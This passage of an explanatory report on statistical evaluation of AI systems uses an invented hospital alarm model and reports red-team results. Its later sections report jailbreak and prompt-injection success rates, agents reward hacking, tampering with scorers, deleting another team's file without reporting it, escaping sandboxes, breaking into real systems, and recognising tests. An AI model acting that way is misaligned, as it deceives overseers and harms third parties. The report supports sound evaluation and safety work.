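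If the scores were calibrated, the hospital could calculate a threshold from the harm of a false alarm, *C*, and the harm of a missed patient, *M*. Assume that an alarm prevents the second harm. For a patient whose chance of deteriorating is *p*, raising an alarm has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*, and not raising one has an expected harm of *pM*. An alarm is therefore better whenever *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *M*). If missing a patient is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/20, or 0.05. A threshold of 0.6 would mean that a false alarm is one and a half times as bad as a missed patient, which would be hard to defend. Since this model's scores are not true probabilities, the committee should choose a threshold from the counts instead. The assessor should then measure performance on other patients, because a threshold tuned to the test data will look better than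 it is.

### Scores for general-purpose models

Testers usually measure general-purpose models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark, depending on how the tester runs it:

- Prompts: the instructions may include worked examples or none.
- Tools: the model may be able to search the web or run code.
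- Computing budget: a model often does better on hard problems if it can generate more reasoning before it answers.
- Attempts: if a model solves a task 5 per cent of the time, and its attempts are independent, it has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten tries and a 99 per cent chance in a hundred.
- Grader: a human expert, a fixed answer key and another language model may disagree about whether an answer is right.

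How many times an evaluator should run a test depends on what the reader wants to know. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), contrasts a single trial, which fits a customer who asks once, with asking the same question in hundreds of different ways, which fits a criminal who keeps trying. The guide also warns that a language model used as a grader can make systematic mistakes, such as miscounting refusals, and recommends that people check a sample of the grades.

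Reporting only results with safeguards switched on can also make a model look less dangerous than it would be if users bypassed them, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Sometimes the developer changes the test itself. For its model o3, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols into open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. That may well be an improvement, but readers can no longer compare the score with results from the original version.

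### Error bars on benchmark scores

A benchmark score should be reported with an interval for the same reason that sensitivity should. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95 per cent interval is 74 to 89 per cent, which matches the Wilson formula. Some reports give a standard error instead, which for independent questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 3.8 points here. A 95 per cent interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the score.

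ISED adds that a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better than the first, because the intervals overlap. That is true in this case, but requiring that the intervals not overlap is too strict a test in general. On 1,000 questions, scores of 83 and 87 per cent would have intervals of about 81 to 85 and 85 to 89, which overlap slightly. But the 4-point difference has a margin of error of 3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When both models answer the same questions, the assessor can compare them question by question, which usually gives a more precise result.

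These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but often they are not. A benchmark might contain 20 passages of text with five questions about each, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Clustered standard errors account for this correlation. If each group has *m* questions and the correlation between answers in the same group is *r*, the clustered standard error is the ordinary one multiplied by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). If *r* is 0.5 in this invented benchmark, the multiplier is √3, and the standard error grows from 3.8 to 6.5 points. The 100 questions provide about as much information as 33 independent ones.

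McCaslin and colleagues give a sample description of a test with 48 questions, each containing about six laboratory steps to check for errors. Counting these steps as about 288 separate results would be a mistake. The hospital's assessor would make the same mistake by treating 24 hourly scores from one patient as scores from 24 patients, so the invented test used only one hour per patient.

It can also be unclear whether the interval is meant to cover benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes in its statistical report AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy, which is what most readers care about, is how well it would do on the wider range of questions that the test represents. NIST warns that some ways of computing benchmark metrics give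 invalid estimates of uncertainty or rely on unrecognised assumptions.

The difference matters when a tester runs the same questions several times. If *n* questions are each run *k* times, the squared standard error for generalized accuracy is roughly

*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*)

where *B* measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, and *W* measures how inconsistent its answers to the same question are. Suppose *B* is 0.10 and *W* is 0.041 for the model that scored 83 per cent on 100 questions. One run gives a standard error of 3.8 points, and ten runs give 3.2. A thousand runs would hardly reduce it further, because extra runs do nothing about the choice of questions. An analyst who counted the ten runs as 1,000 separate questions would report 1.2 points, which is far too small.

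NIST separates these sources of variation using generalized linear mixed models, a standard statistical method that allows for differences between questions and between the language models under test. It tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. In many cases the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. It also estimated each question's difficulty, which can help testers find faulty questions. The extra precision depends on whether the statistical model's assumptions fit the data.

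An average can also hide inconsistency. One AI agent might complete the same 80 tasks out of 100 every time, while another completes each of the 100 tasks four times out of five. Both score 80 per cent, but a business could plan around the first agent much more easily. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to separate NIST guidance on running benchmarks, presents its researchers' findings on the reliability of agents.

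### Contamination

A model may do well on a test because its training data included the questions. Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers once they are published. This is called contamination. It makes the score a poor guide to how the model will handle new questions, and confidence intervals do not account for it.

Test makers sometimes put "canary strings" in their published data, distinctive pieces of text that help show whether the data is in a training set. ISED recommends keeping some questions private as well. If a model scores 90 per cent on the public questions and 70 per cent on private ones of similar difficulty, contamination is a likely reason. ISED notes that evaluators still disagree about how much to hold back. A small private set may not be enough, because developers can use the published questions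 to generate similar ones for training.

NIST has also started a programme called AITE that tests models on data they have not been exposed to, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But readers cannot check whether secret questions are any good. They have to trust the body that keeps them, so that body should be independent of the developer.

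In the invented hospital example, the equivalent problem would be the same patient's records appearing in both the training data and the test data. This is less likely because the company trained its model on data from other hospitals, but some patients may have moved between hospitals. The assessor can't rule it out without the company's training records.

### What readers need to interpret or repeat a result

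STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lists what a developer should report about a benchmark evaluation. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though much of it applies to other tests. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups, which the table applies to the invented hospital model.

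| Group | What the developer reports | Equivalent for the hospital model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat that the test concerns, which scores would matter, and a sample question | Why catching deterioration matters, and the criterion |
| Test construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how someone wrote the answer key, and who or what graded the answers | The number of patients, and who decided which of them had deteriorated |
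| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and how the testers tried to get the model's best performance | The version, the threshold and the data feed |
| Model performance | Averages, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Sensitivity and specificity with intervals, and results when blood tests arrive late |
| Baseline performance | How people did on the same test, or another comparison | How many of the same patients the nurses had already noticed |
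| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, and any notable disagreement | The assessor's opinion and its limits |

Under STREAM, a grader gives each criterion 1, 0.5 or 0 points. Information counts only if it appears in the model report, so details found only in the benchmark's paper do not count. A developer can leave out dangerous details without losing points if the report confirms that an independent body received them and includes a statement from that body. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies STREAM to three reports published before the standard was.

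One of the most useful criteria is whether the report specifies which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether the developer fixed them before running the test. In a sample answer, a score below 60 per cent, the novice level, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at fixing laboratory problems. A higher score is only weak evidence of that skill, because multiple-choice questions are much easier than real laboratory work. The developer should also account for sampling error. The hospital looks at the lower end of the interval because it wants to show that its model is good enough, but a developer that wants to show that a capability is absent should check that the upper end is below 60 per cent.

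McCaslin and colleagues say that the standard measures only how well an evaluation is reported. A developer could run a poor evaluation, describe it fully and score well. An assessor would still need that description to find out that the evaluation was poor.

NIST's guidance deals more with how to run the tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the initial public draft of AI 800-2, which NIST released in January 2026 and took comments on until the end of March. The draft's three parts cover defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST also sought comments on a four-stage method organisations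 can use to design their own tests. The method could suit a hospital, since no public benchmark represents its wards.

The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) is a joint guide to automated evaluations from government testing bodies in several countries. It doesn't cover how to build evaluations or interpret the results, so a tester could follow it carefully and still give the hospital's committee numbers that its members don't know how to use.

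To let readers repeat a test, a report should include the model version, all the settings, the full instructions given to the model, the questions or a way to access them, and the instructions given to the grader. Readers who only want to interpret the result need less, but they do need to know who ran the test and what interest the tester had in the outcome, which ISED also wants disclosed.

### OpenAI's card for a child-safety classifier

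In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card with detailed performance figures for a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Developers had rarely published such figures in this field. Online platforms can recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints, but they need classifiers to find new ones. In April, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) had complained in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that these classifiers were widely used although outsiders could not tell how well they worked. Possessing the test images is a crime in most places, and no company wanted to be the first to publish imperfect results.

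The card breaks down results for photographs and AI-generated images by age, race and sex, and covers the trade-off between precision and recall. In a test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images than its existing tool and find about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also said that an image flagged by the new classifier was about twice as likely to show abuse. That follows from the first result, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52 per cent as many flags makes each flag 1/0.52, or 1.9, times as likely to be right. Both figures are relative, so a platform deciding how many reviewers to hire would also need the absolute precision.

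Three companies that tested the classifier early reported different measures, so their results are not comparable. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is a measure of precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations, which is a measure of recall for one kind of image. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier.

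Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, praised the detail on precision and recall, the sections on evaluation and limitations, and above all the subgroup results. The main detection signal flagged about 61.3 per cent of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups. Even if only 40 abusive images were tagged as showing Black children, the upper end of the Wilson interval for that group would be about 75 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap unless the group was very small. If the test images are representative, the classifier is more likely to miss abuse of Black children than abuse of other children.

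Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement. They also object to using US racial categories, which do not measure physical appearance. François and colleagues had asked for results by skin tone, which is closer to what an image classifier responds to. Nobody can tell whether competing products do better, because their makers publish no such cards.

ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) lists other gaps that OpenAI acknowledges in the card. The classifier does less well on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. The card also explains that precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, for the same reason that the hospital model's alarms would be less reliable on quieter wards. ROOST is a non-profit organisation that makes free safety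 tools, and it had connected its own software to the classifier in time for the launch. Its founding president, Camille François, is one of the reviewers who praised the card, so not all the praise comes from disinterested outsiders, though the reviewers did publicise the card's most damaging figure.

The figures are OpenAI's own, apart from the early testers' results. A national centre for missing and exploited children helped with the evaluation, but that is not the same as an independent assessor's conclusion. OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks. François and colleagues suggest that a trusted organisation could keep a secure set of verified images and run developers' models on it. Developers would then get results without handling the images, and the test would be protected from contamination.

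### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test has construct validity if it measures what the report claims it measures. A score of 83 per cent on a medical exam, even with a narrow confidence interval and no contamination, does not show that a model gives safe advice to a patient who leaves out an important symptom.

The test of the invented hospital model has the same problem. Deterioration includes needing intensive care, but the records show only who was admitted, which depends partly on whether a bed was free. If a nurse noticed a patient getting worse and early treatment kept the patient out of intensive care, the test counts the model's alarm as false.

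The sensitivity of 82 per cent may also overstate how much the model helps. Doctors order more blood tests for patients they are worried about, so the model may partly be detecting the doctors' worry. If nurses had already called a doctor for 120 of the 164 patients the model caught, the model would have given useful warning for at most 44. The committee could ask the assessor to count only the alarms that came before anyone on the ward had acted, which is closer to what the hospital is paying for.

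*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that most evaluations measure outputs, such as benchmark scores and refusal rates, when people's trust should depend on outcomes, or what happens to people once an organisation uses the system. It adds that advanced models can increasingly recognise a test and change their behaviour, so a score may not represent what the model does in ordinary use.

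Outcomes are harder to measure, however, and most of the evidence is available only after the hospital has had to decide whether to approve the model. Before deciding, the hospital could run the model silently for a few months, recording its alarms without showing them to nurses. That would test its predictions on current patients but would not show whether the alarms help. To find that out, the hospital would have to turn the alarms on in some wards and not others, and compare how many patients die or need intensive care.

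## How robustness and unwanted behaviour are tested and reported

A model is robust if it keeps performing well when conditions change. The test on the invented hospital's records measured how well the model performed under last year's conditions. Next year the hospital may buy new equipment, a faulty sensor may send the model meaningless data, or someone may deliberately try to make the model fail. Each of these needs a different kind of test.

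### New places and new equipment

An assessor tests for natural change by running the model on data from hospitals, periods or equipment that the developer did not use. The assessor reports each result separately because an overall figure can hide a problem. Suppose the invented hospital replaced its blood analyser partway through the year. Before the change, 150 of the test patients deteriorated and the model caught 129 of them, or 86 per cent. Afterwards it caught 35 of 50, or 70 per cent. Together these give the 82 per cent in the earlier test. The 16-point gap is slightly wider than its 14-point margin of error, so the new analyser may well have made the model worse. The hospital will keep using that analyser, so 70 per cent is probably the better guide to next year, although it comes from only 50 patients.

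The report should list the sites, dates and equipment and state who chose them, because a company that has tested its model at ten hospitals could publish only the best three results. It should also state whether every site measured deterioration in the same way. If sites count admissions to intensive care, for example, the figures depend partly on how many beds each hospital has. Monitoring covers changes after the assessment.

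### Faulty and unusual data

To test how the model handles bad input, the assessor takes ordinary test cases, damages them in a known way and runs the model again. Both runs use the same patients, so any difference comes from the damage. In the invented example, delaying all the blood results by four hours might reduce sensitivity from 82 to 74 per cent. The report should describe each kind of damage, how severe it was and how often it happens on the wards. The robustness result in the AI Verify sample would be more useful to a lender who knew whether real loan applications vary as much as the altered data did.

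The assessor should also count how often the system detects that something is wrong. If a sensor slips off and records a pulse of zero, the software should warn the nurse, because a normal-looking score would be worse than no score.

### Deliberate attacks

Red-teamers are testers who act as attackers. At the hospital, they might check whether somebody on the ward's network could suppress alarms. With general-purpose models, they mostly look for jailbreaks (ways round a model's safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in a web page or document for the model to read).

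The results of robustness tests are usually given as a success rate or a length of time. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the institute's red-teamers took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round the rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next. The government describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement, though the red-teamers could still bypass every system they tested. These times are for skilled professionals. A beginner might never succeed, or might succeed at once by using a published method.

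Gray Swan (2025), a security company, published a more detailed report on a public competition held with the same institute. The competition lasted a month, offered $171,800 in prizes and covered 44 kinds of harmful behaviour in 22 models. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and 62,000 of them (3.4 per cent) succeeded.

Red-teaming results depend heavily on the testers' skill. Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. In one of its tallies, only 1,179 of 4,508 red-teamers (26 per cent) broke a model. A developer who hired five of these people at random would have had a 22 per cent chance of getting none who had broken one.

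A report that states only that "red-teaming found no serious problems" is therefore almost worthless. Readers need to know who the testers were, what experience they had, how long they spent and who paid them. They also need to know whether the safeguards were on, how much of the system's inner workings the testers could see, and whether the developer changed anything afterwards. For the invented model, a useful sentence would be, "Two testers with experience of hospital networks spent eight days trying to suppress alarms, using an ordinary nurse's account and no source code, and did not succeed."

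Repeated attempts matter here as they do for benchmark scores. In the tracker, GPT-6.2 Astra has a 1.4 per cent chance of a break in one attempt on the test of chemical-weapons safeguards, which would rise to 76 per cent over a hundred independent attempts. News reports can obscure the number of attempts. In Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, a news story about the tracker, one model fell to prompt injection in "94.3% of 15 attempts", but 94.3 per cent of 15 is not a whole number. The figure probably means that 94.3 per cent of attacks succeeded within 15 tries. A success rate of only about 17 per cent per try would be enough to produce that.

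### How little a clean result proves

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of its uses. The chance that testers see no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1 per cent. A product used a million times a day would fail 10,000 times a day at that rate. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, testers would need three million clean trials. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

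Whether a 1 per cent failure rate is acceptable depends on the use. If the hypothetical assessor sends 300 test alerts and all reach a nurse, the hospital could still lose one alert in a hundred, or one every five days at 20 alerts a day.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 trials were 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the system always did the same thing in a given scenario, the testers would have only 30 independent results and the bound would be 10 per cent. If the assessor sent all 300 alerts during the day, the bound would not apply to nights, when the nurse's phone might be on a charger.

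The bound means very little against attackers, because they don't pick inputs at random. If only one message in ten million gets past a safeguard, 300 random trials would almost certainly find nothing, but an attacker who finds that message can send it every time and tell others. The failure rate then depends on what attackers have learned, which changes from week to week.

Testers also have to recognise failures when they occur. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of its models' work for cases where a model had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a batch of records in which a fourth was later found. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

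In its account of the model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic is careful to write that its monitoring "did not find any instances" of certain kinds of deception, which leaves open the possibility that the monitoring missed some. It also reports some other unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. A completion is one output from the model, and a long task may take hundreds. If a task took 100 completions and the actions were spread evenly, up to 1 per cent of tasks could be affected.

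### Cheating by agents

An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, for example by running commands and editing files. Agents sometimes cheat by satisfying the checks on a task while violating its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan's tracker reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, this rate ranges from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

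The fewer the runs, the larger the difference that chance could produce. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. One variant per scenario would give 125 runs, and a score of 0.8 per cent would then be a single run. Since 62.8 per cent of 125 is not a whole number, some scenarios probably had several variants, but the lowest scores must still depend on a small number of incidents. Chance cannot explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent, but it could explain smaller ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.8, so it could be nearly as good as the leader or nearly as bad as Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0.

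The score also depends on the choice of scenarios. Each one makes up 4 per cent of the score, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others gets 4 per cent, the same as a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. A company whose agents spend all day on the task where the first model always cheats could not use that model. Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so a buyer can look for the one closest to its own work. Models also rank differently on other behaviour. For example, Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection.

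Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. The cheating rate counts this the same as fooling a scorer, although deleting the file does real damage and fooling a scorer mostly misleads whoever relies on the score. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself under a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

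A single set of runs can give several cheating rates. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of runs on average, but only 26.1 per cent honestly. Dishonest passes were therefore about 15 per cent of all runs and 37 per cent of all passes. Kouremetis contrasts the 37 per cent with NIST's finding of cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs from a cybersecurity benchmark, but part of the difference comes from dividing by passes instead of all logs.

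Kouremetis, whose employer sells security tools, also found that strict instructions cut another measure of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more. In the study's 1,518 runs, each of 22 models tried each of 23 tasks only once under each of three versions of the instructions, so a rise in a single model could easily be chance.

Most reported cheating rates are probably too low, because undetected cheating is not counted. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it goes outside a task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. It used a language model to search the records and describes the results as lower bounds. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent) and GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4 per cent), a difference within the margin of error. NIST had people confirm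 the cases of successful cheating that its tool found, but warned that the tool could have missed others.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in the tasks and using software to detect when an agent takes one. This makes the count reliable for the planted shortcuts, but agents may find others.

A rate of unwanted behaviour measured on one agent may not apply to a team, so a buyer who plans to run agents in groups needs a test on groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the teammates who saw it also cheated.

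### The sandbox results for Claude Mythos 5.2

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

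*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests whether agents escape their sandboxes. An agent gets a routine task in a flawed sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), says the test has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never authorise the agent to leave. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the flawed one.

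Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of behaviour, and the rate depends heavily on which one counts as a failure. The 3.1 per cent figure appears to belong to the second row of this table.

| What counts as a failure | Results |
|---|---|
| Reaching outside, or trying to | 21 to 32 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models |
| Using something from outside | 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2, 39 per cent for Mythos 5 |
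| Using it without reasonable grounds to think this was allowed | 0.6 to 1.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5 |

A headline such as *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) cannot convey this. The first row, where the newer models still do badly, is relevant to a security manager who wants agents to stay inside the sandbox at all times. The third row is relevant to someone who worries mainly about what agents do once outside.

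The improvement since Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which scored 3.3 per cent, could be chance. The scenarios are meant to be tempting, and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, so none of these rates is an estimate of how often escapes happen in ordinary use, as Anthropic also warns. With three extra protections, including a clear description of the sandbox's rules, five models had no failures of the third kind. If each model ran all 1,700 scenarios, its true rate of such failures could still be nearly 0.2 per cent under the 3/*n* rule.

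Some rates come from far fewer runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, or 21 per cent (interval 11 to 35 per cent). The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, so the figure applies only to that set-up.

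### When models recognise a test

All these results could be misleading if a model recognises that it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness) and behaves differently as a result. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

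Developers now disclose that models may recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, which it said made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

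A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity. An investigator reviews each record with tools for reading that activity, and a judge scores the record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of audit records, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. This figure is not comparable with UK AISI's 96 per cent, because a model can consider that it is in a test without acting on the thought.

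The main complaint in that critique is that Anthropic says little about whether awareness of being tested makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers don't know how to adjust the results. A model that suspects a test may behave better, but it may also behave worse, because a model that thinks nothing is real may take more liberties. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its records, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

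The 3/*n* rule can be used to estimate how much evidence could be lost when an agent suspects it is being tested. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on its failure rate. If it suspected a test in 960 of those runs and would have behaved well in them regardless of how it behaves elsewhere, only 40 runs are informative about ordinary use, and the bound rises to about 7.5 per cent. If suspecting a test does not change the agent's behaviour, all 1,000 runs count and the bound remains 0.3 per cent.

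An assessor can narrow this range by running the same scenarios in more and less realistic versions and reporting the failure rate for each version, as well as for runs with and without signs that the model suspected a test. Similar rates strengthen the case for relying on the test, although the model may have recognised the test in some of the runs without signs.

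## How test results become a statement of risk

A test score describes how a model behaves. To estimate the risk that this behavior will harm somebody, the assessor also has to find out who could be harmed and how, how often people use the model, and what could prevent a mistake from causing an injury. For example, a general-purpose model that tests show has expert knowledge of dangerous viruses poses little risk if twenty vetted scientists use it on a closed network. It would pose a much greater risk in a product with weak safeguards and millions of anonymous users.

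### The risk from missed patients

A risk assessment usually has five steps:

1. Identify the hazards, meaning the things that could go wrong.
2. Specify the path from each hazard to a harmed person.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, before and after safeguards.
4. Compare what is left, the residual risk, with a tolerance fixed beforehand.
5. Name the person who accepts the remainder.

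At the invented hospital, the model may fail to raise an alarm, or a nurse may not answer one. False alarms may draw nurses away from other patients, and nurses may come to trust the model and make fewer rounds. Test scores cover missed patients and false alarms but not unanswered alarms or reduced rounds, so the assessor has to interview nurses and read incident records to find those.

Suppose 40,000 patients a year pass through the general wards and 4,000 of them deteriorate, which fits the 20 or so alerts a day assumed earlier. The model misses 18 per cent of those 4,000, or 720 patients. A missed patient is harmed only if no nurse notices the deterioration in time and the delay makes a difference.

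In the earlier example, nurses had already called a doctor for 120 of the 164 patients whom the model caught, or 73 per cent. They probably notice a smaller share of the patients whom the model misses. The model uses many of the signs that nurses look for, so the patients it misses often seem well to nurses too. Suppose the records show that nurses had called a doctor for only 18 of the 36 missed patients in the test. Then 360 patients a year would go unnoticed, compared with 193 if nurses noticed 73 per cent. If one in ten of these patients dies or suffers lasting harm that prompt treatment would have prevented, the hospital should expect 36 such cases a year, rather than about 19.

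| Path to harm | Patients a year | Seriously harmed without safeguards | Safeguards | Seriously harmed with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model raises no alarm | 720 | 72 | Nurses on their rounds notice half | 36 |
| Nobody answers a correct alarm | 164 | 16 | Nurses notice 73 per cent, and a second nurse answers four in five of the remaining alarms | 1 |

A rough estimate of the residual risk on these two paths is 37 patients seriously harmed a year. The test included only 36 missed patients, so the true share whom nurses notice could be anywhere from about 34 to 66 per cent. That uncertainty alone puts the number harmed between roughly 26 and 48. The one-in-ten figure is a clinical judgment, and doubling it would double the total. With the hospital's new blood analyser, the model caught only 70 per cent of deteriorating patients. At that rate, about 60 patients a year would come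 to serious harm if nurses still noticed half of those the model missed.

Suppose the committee decided in January to tolerate no more than 45 cases a year. The central estimate meets that limit, but the upper end of the range exceeds it, and the figure for the new analyser is well over. However, without the model the nurses would notice only 138 of every 200 deteriorating patients, and about 124 patients a year would come to serious harm. If it applied the limit strictly, the committee could therefore reject a model that halves the harm. It should have stated whether the limit was absolute or relative to current care, and it could use both kinds. It might approve the model for three months, require the company to adjust it to the new analyser in that time, and have the medical director sign to accept a stated number of expected cases.

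### Why risk matrices mislead

Many organisations replace these estimates with a risk matrix. They score each hazard from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity, multiply the two scores, and colour the result green, amber or red.

Multiplying likelihood and severity scores is unsound because the scores are only ranks. A likelihood of 4 does not mean twice as likely as 2. On many scales, each step represents roughly a tenfold increase. Suppose one hazard has likelihood 1 and severity 5, which scores 5, and another has likelihood 2 and severity 3, which scores 6. With tenfold steps, the second hazard is ten times as likely but a hundredth as severe, so its expected harm is a tenth of the first's. The matrix therefore ranks the rare catastrophe below a less serious risk. Adding the scores would give the right order on such a scale, because each score works as an exponent of ten, and adding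 exponents multiplies the quantities.

The colours also depend on how the hospital divides up the hazards. If it lists missed patients as one hazard, 36 cases a year might be red. If it lists them separately for twelve wards, each row has three cases and might be amber. A safeguard that cuts the harm from 28 cases to 14 may leave the colour unchanged because both numbers fall in the same band. A matrix can help a team decide which of fifty hazards to examine first, but the committee should base its approval on the estimated number of harmed patients and the range around it.

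### Safety cases

The estimate of 37 patients depends on several claims, some much better supported than others. A safety case sets out such claims and the evidence for each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies safety engineering to the most capable AI models, uses a standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024).

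For the invented hospital, the main claim might be, "With version 3.1 in use on adult general wards, missed and unanswered alarms seriously harm no more than 45 patients a year." The table shows the claims that support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses no more than 20 per cent of deteriorating patients | It caught 164 of 200 | It caught only 35 of 50 with the new blood analyser |
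| Nurses notice at least half of those it misses | They had called a doctor for 18 of 36 | The sample is small, and nurses may make fewer rounds once they trust the model |
| A nurse answers 99 per cent of alarms | All 300 test alerts reached a phone | A nurse can receive an alert and still not act on it |
| No more than one in ten unnoticed patients suffers serious harm | Doctors reviewed past cases | The doctors disagreed about several |
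| No other path causes serious harm on this scale | Interviews and incident records | The team may have overlooked one |

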